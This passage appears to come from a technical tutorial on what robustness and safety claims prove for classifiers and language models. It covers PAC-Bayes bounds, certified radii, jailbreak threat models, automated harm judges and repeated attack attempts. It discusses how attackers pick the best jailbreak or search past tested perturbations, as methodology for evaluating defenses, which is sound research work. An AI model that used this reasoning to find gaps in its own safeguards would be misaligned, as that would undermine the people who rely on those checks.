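PAC-Bayes bounds can cover neural networks if the weights are random. The developer first chooses a distribution $Q_0$ over the weights, without using the images used to compute the bound. Training then produces a new distribution $Q$, and the network's weights are drawn from $Q$. The further $Q$ is from $Q_0$, the more the network may have memorized its training images, and the weaker the bound.

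Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*, combined this approach with randomized smoothing. They count a training image as a failure unless the smoothed network labels it correctly with a certified radius of at least $R$. Let $\hat r$ be the average share of failures among $n$ training images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the adversarial risk is no higher than the largest $r$ that satisfies

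$$\hat r\ln\frac{\hat r}{r}+(1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-r}\;\le\;\frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side measures the gap between the two failure rates, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q$ is from $Q_0$. Suppose $n$ is 50,000, $\hat r$ is 0.40 and $\delta$ is 0.05. If the divergence is 500, the risk is at most 0.47. If the divergence is 50,000, the limit rises to 0.94, which is nearly useless. Bounds this weak or weaker are common for neural networks. In an example from *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), the bound for a network with only 100 units is uninformative even with a million training examples.

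Mustafa and colleagues obtained informative bounds for a CIFAR-10 network with 41 million parameters, and the bounds were barely higher than the certified risk on held-out images. They also had to learn $Q_0$ from data, because the trained network did no better than guessing when they chose $Q_0$ without data.

The theorem allows the attacker to know the network's drawn weights, use unlimited computing power, and move any new image by a Euclidean distance of less than $R$. The bound limits the average risk over possible draws of the weights, so the one draw a company deploys could have a higher risk. It also assumes an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies.

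The earlier *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) covers a much weaker attacker. It bounds the error under one randomly drawn change, and under the worst of $n$ drawn changes. In their experiments, Viallard, Vidot and colleagues drew the changes by attacking an earlier version of the model and adding a little random noise to the result. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, they report bounds of 6.5% for one change and 13.7% for the worst of 100. They also prove that neither error can exceed the adversarial risk, so an upper bound on either does not bound the adversarial risk from above, and the guarantee does not cover an attacker who searches for a better change.

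### The allowed set for a language model

It is easy to define a precise set of allowed prompts, such as every prompt of up to 100,000 tokens. One working jailbreak proves a failure under this threat model, but nobody can prove a useful upper bound on the risk for an ordinary chatbot. Provable defenses therefore use smaller sets, such as the suffixes of limited length in erase-and-check. For prompt injections, the set could be every text that fits into one document. The claim should also state whether a prompt that already contains the forbidden answer counts as an attack.

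A sample of jailbreaks is no substitute for an allowed set. *Lumos* (2025) gives certified limits for ten requests, each combined with 50 random jailbreaks. For the median request, the model Qwen3-4B responds safely at least 77% of the time. This rate is an average over the random jailbreaks, so it may not hold against an attacker, who would use the best one. For three of the requests, the model responds safely at most 21% of the time on average. This upper limit also holds against an attacker who chooses the best jailbreak, because that jailbreak works at least as often as the average one.

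### Who decides that an answer is harmful

For a lower bound, people only have to check the answers that the tester counted as successful attacks. Suppose an automated judge marks 430 answers as harmful, and people check a random 100 of them and find that five are not harmful. Then, with 95% confidence, at least about 386 of the 430 are truly harmful.

An upper bound is harder to prove, because the judge must not miss a harmful answer to any allowed prompt. For *Breaking the Assumptions*, three people checked a sample of the automated judge's labels. This measures the judge's errors on typical answers, but an attacker may look for answers that the judge gets wrong. A strict claim must therefore include the judge in its definition of harm, or use a criterion that software can check exactly, such as whether an agent sent an email.

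Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, show how far apart the upper and lower limits on the probability of a harmful answer can be, even for one fixed prompt and a simple judge. They asked Llama 3.2 3B a question about explosives and counted an answer as harmful if it contained one of three chemical names. Ordinary sampling produced no such answer, which gave an upper limit of 5.2% in one setting. For the lower limit, they searched the tree of possible answers and added up the exact probabilities of the harmful branches they found, a sum that can't exceed the true probability. In the same setting it came to about four in ten million, so the two limits differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Neither limit applies if an attacker can change the prompt.

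### Repeated attempts and changing inputs

An attacker can ask again, so the threat model has to state how many attempts are allowed, and the tester should count a request as a failure if any attempt works.

Counting by request also avoids the error of treating repeated runs of the same prompt as independent. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports intervals based on 5,000 runs, with five random seeds for each of 1,000 prompts. Runs of the same prompt tend to have similar results. If they always agreed, the test would contain only 1,000 independent results, and the correct interval would be about 2.2 times as wide.

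Inputs also change after a test. Campi and colleagues prove a bound for this case that requires a limit $\mu$ on the average distance between old and new inputs, when someone pairs them up as closely as possible. At most a share $\mu/R$ of the pairs can then be more than $R$ apart, so

$$\text{error rate on new inputs}\;\le\;\text{adversarial risk on old inputs at distance }R+\frac{\mu}{R}$$

In their example, $\mu$ is 0.001, and the best choice of $R$ is 0.023. The second term is then 4.3%, and the whole bound is 20.9%. The worst shift they constructed produced an error rate of 11.8%.

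This works for measurements with a natural distance between them. Applying it to prompts would require a distance between texts and a proven limit on how far users' requests will shift by that measure, and no developer can know what users will request next year. The bound also assumes that the model stays the same, so a developer who retrains it or replaces a filter has to repeat the tests and the proof.

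### What common claims prove

The figures in the second and third rows come from the 1,000-image example.

| Claim | What it proves |
|---|---|
| "The defense survived every attack we tried." | The risk is at least the failure rate in the tests. There is no upper limit. |
| "The model failed on 43% of 1,000 random images under attack." | The population's adversarial risk is at least 0.40, with 95% confidence. |
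| "The model has 35% certified accuracy on 1,000 random images." | The population's adversarial risk is at most 0.68, with 95% confidence, if the proofs match the deployed system. |
| "This image has a certified radius of 0.5." | No change within that distance alters the answer. The answer may be wrong, and someone may already have altered the image. |
| "The guardrail caught all 1,000 random attacks." | It misses fewer than 0.3% of attacks from the same source, with 95% confidence. An attacker can use a different source. |
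| "At most 5% of answers to this prompt are harmful." | The limit holds for one prompt, one judge and one answer at a time. |
| "The error is at most 14% under the worst of 100 random changes." | The limit holds for changes drawn from that source. A search may find worse ones. |
| "No classifier can have a risk below 0.1." | No defense can do better on that task and threat model, if the assumptions about the data are true. |
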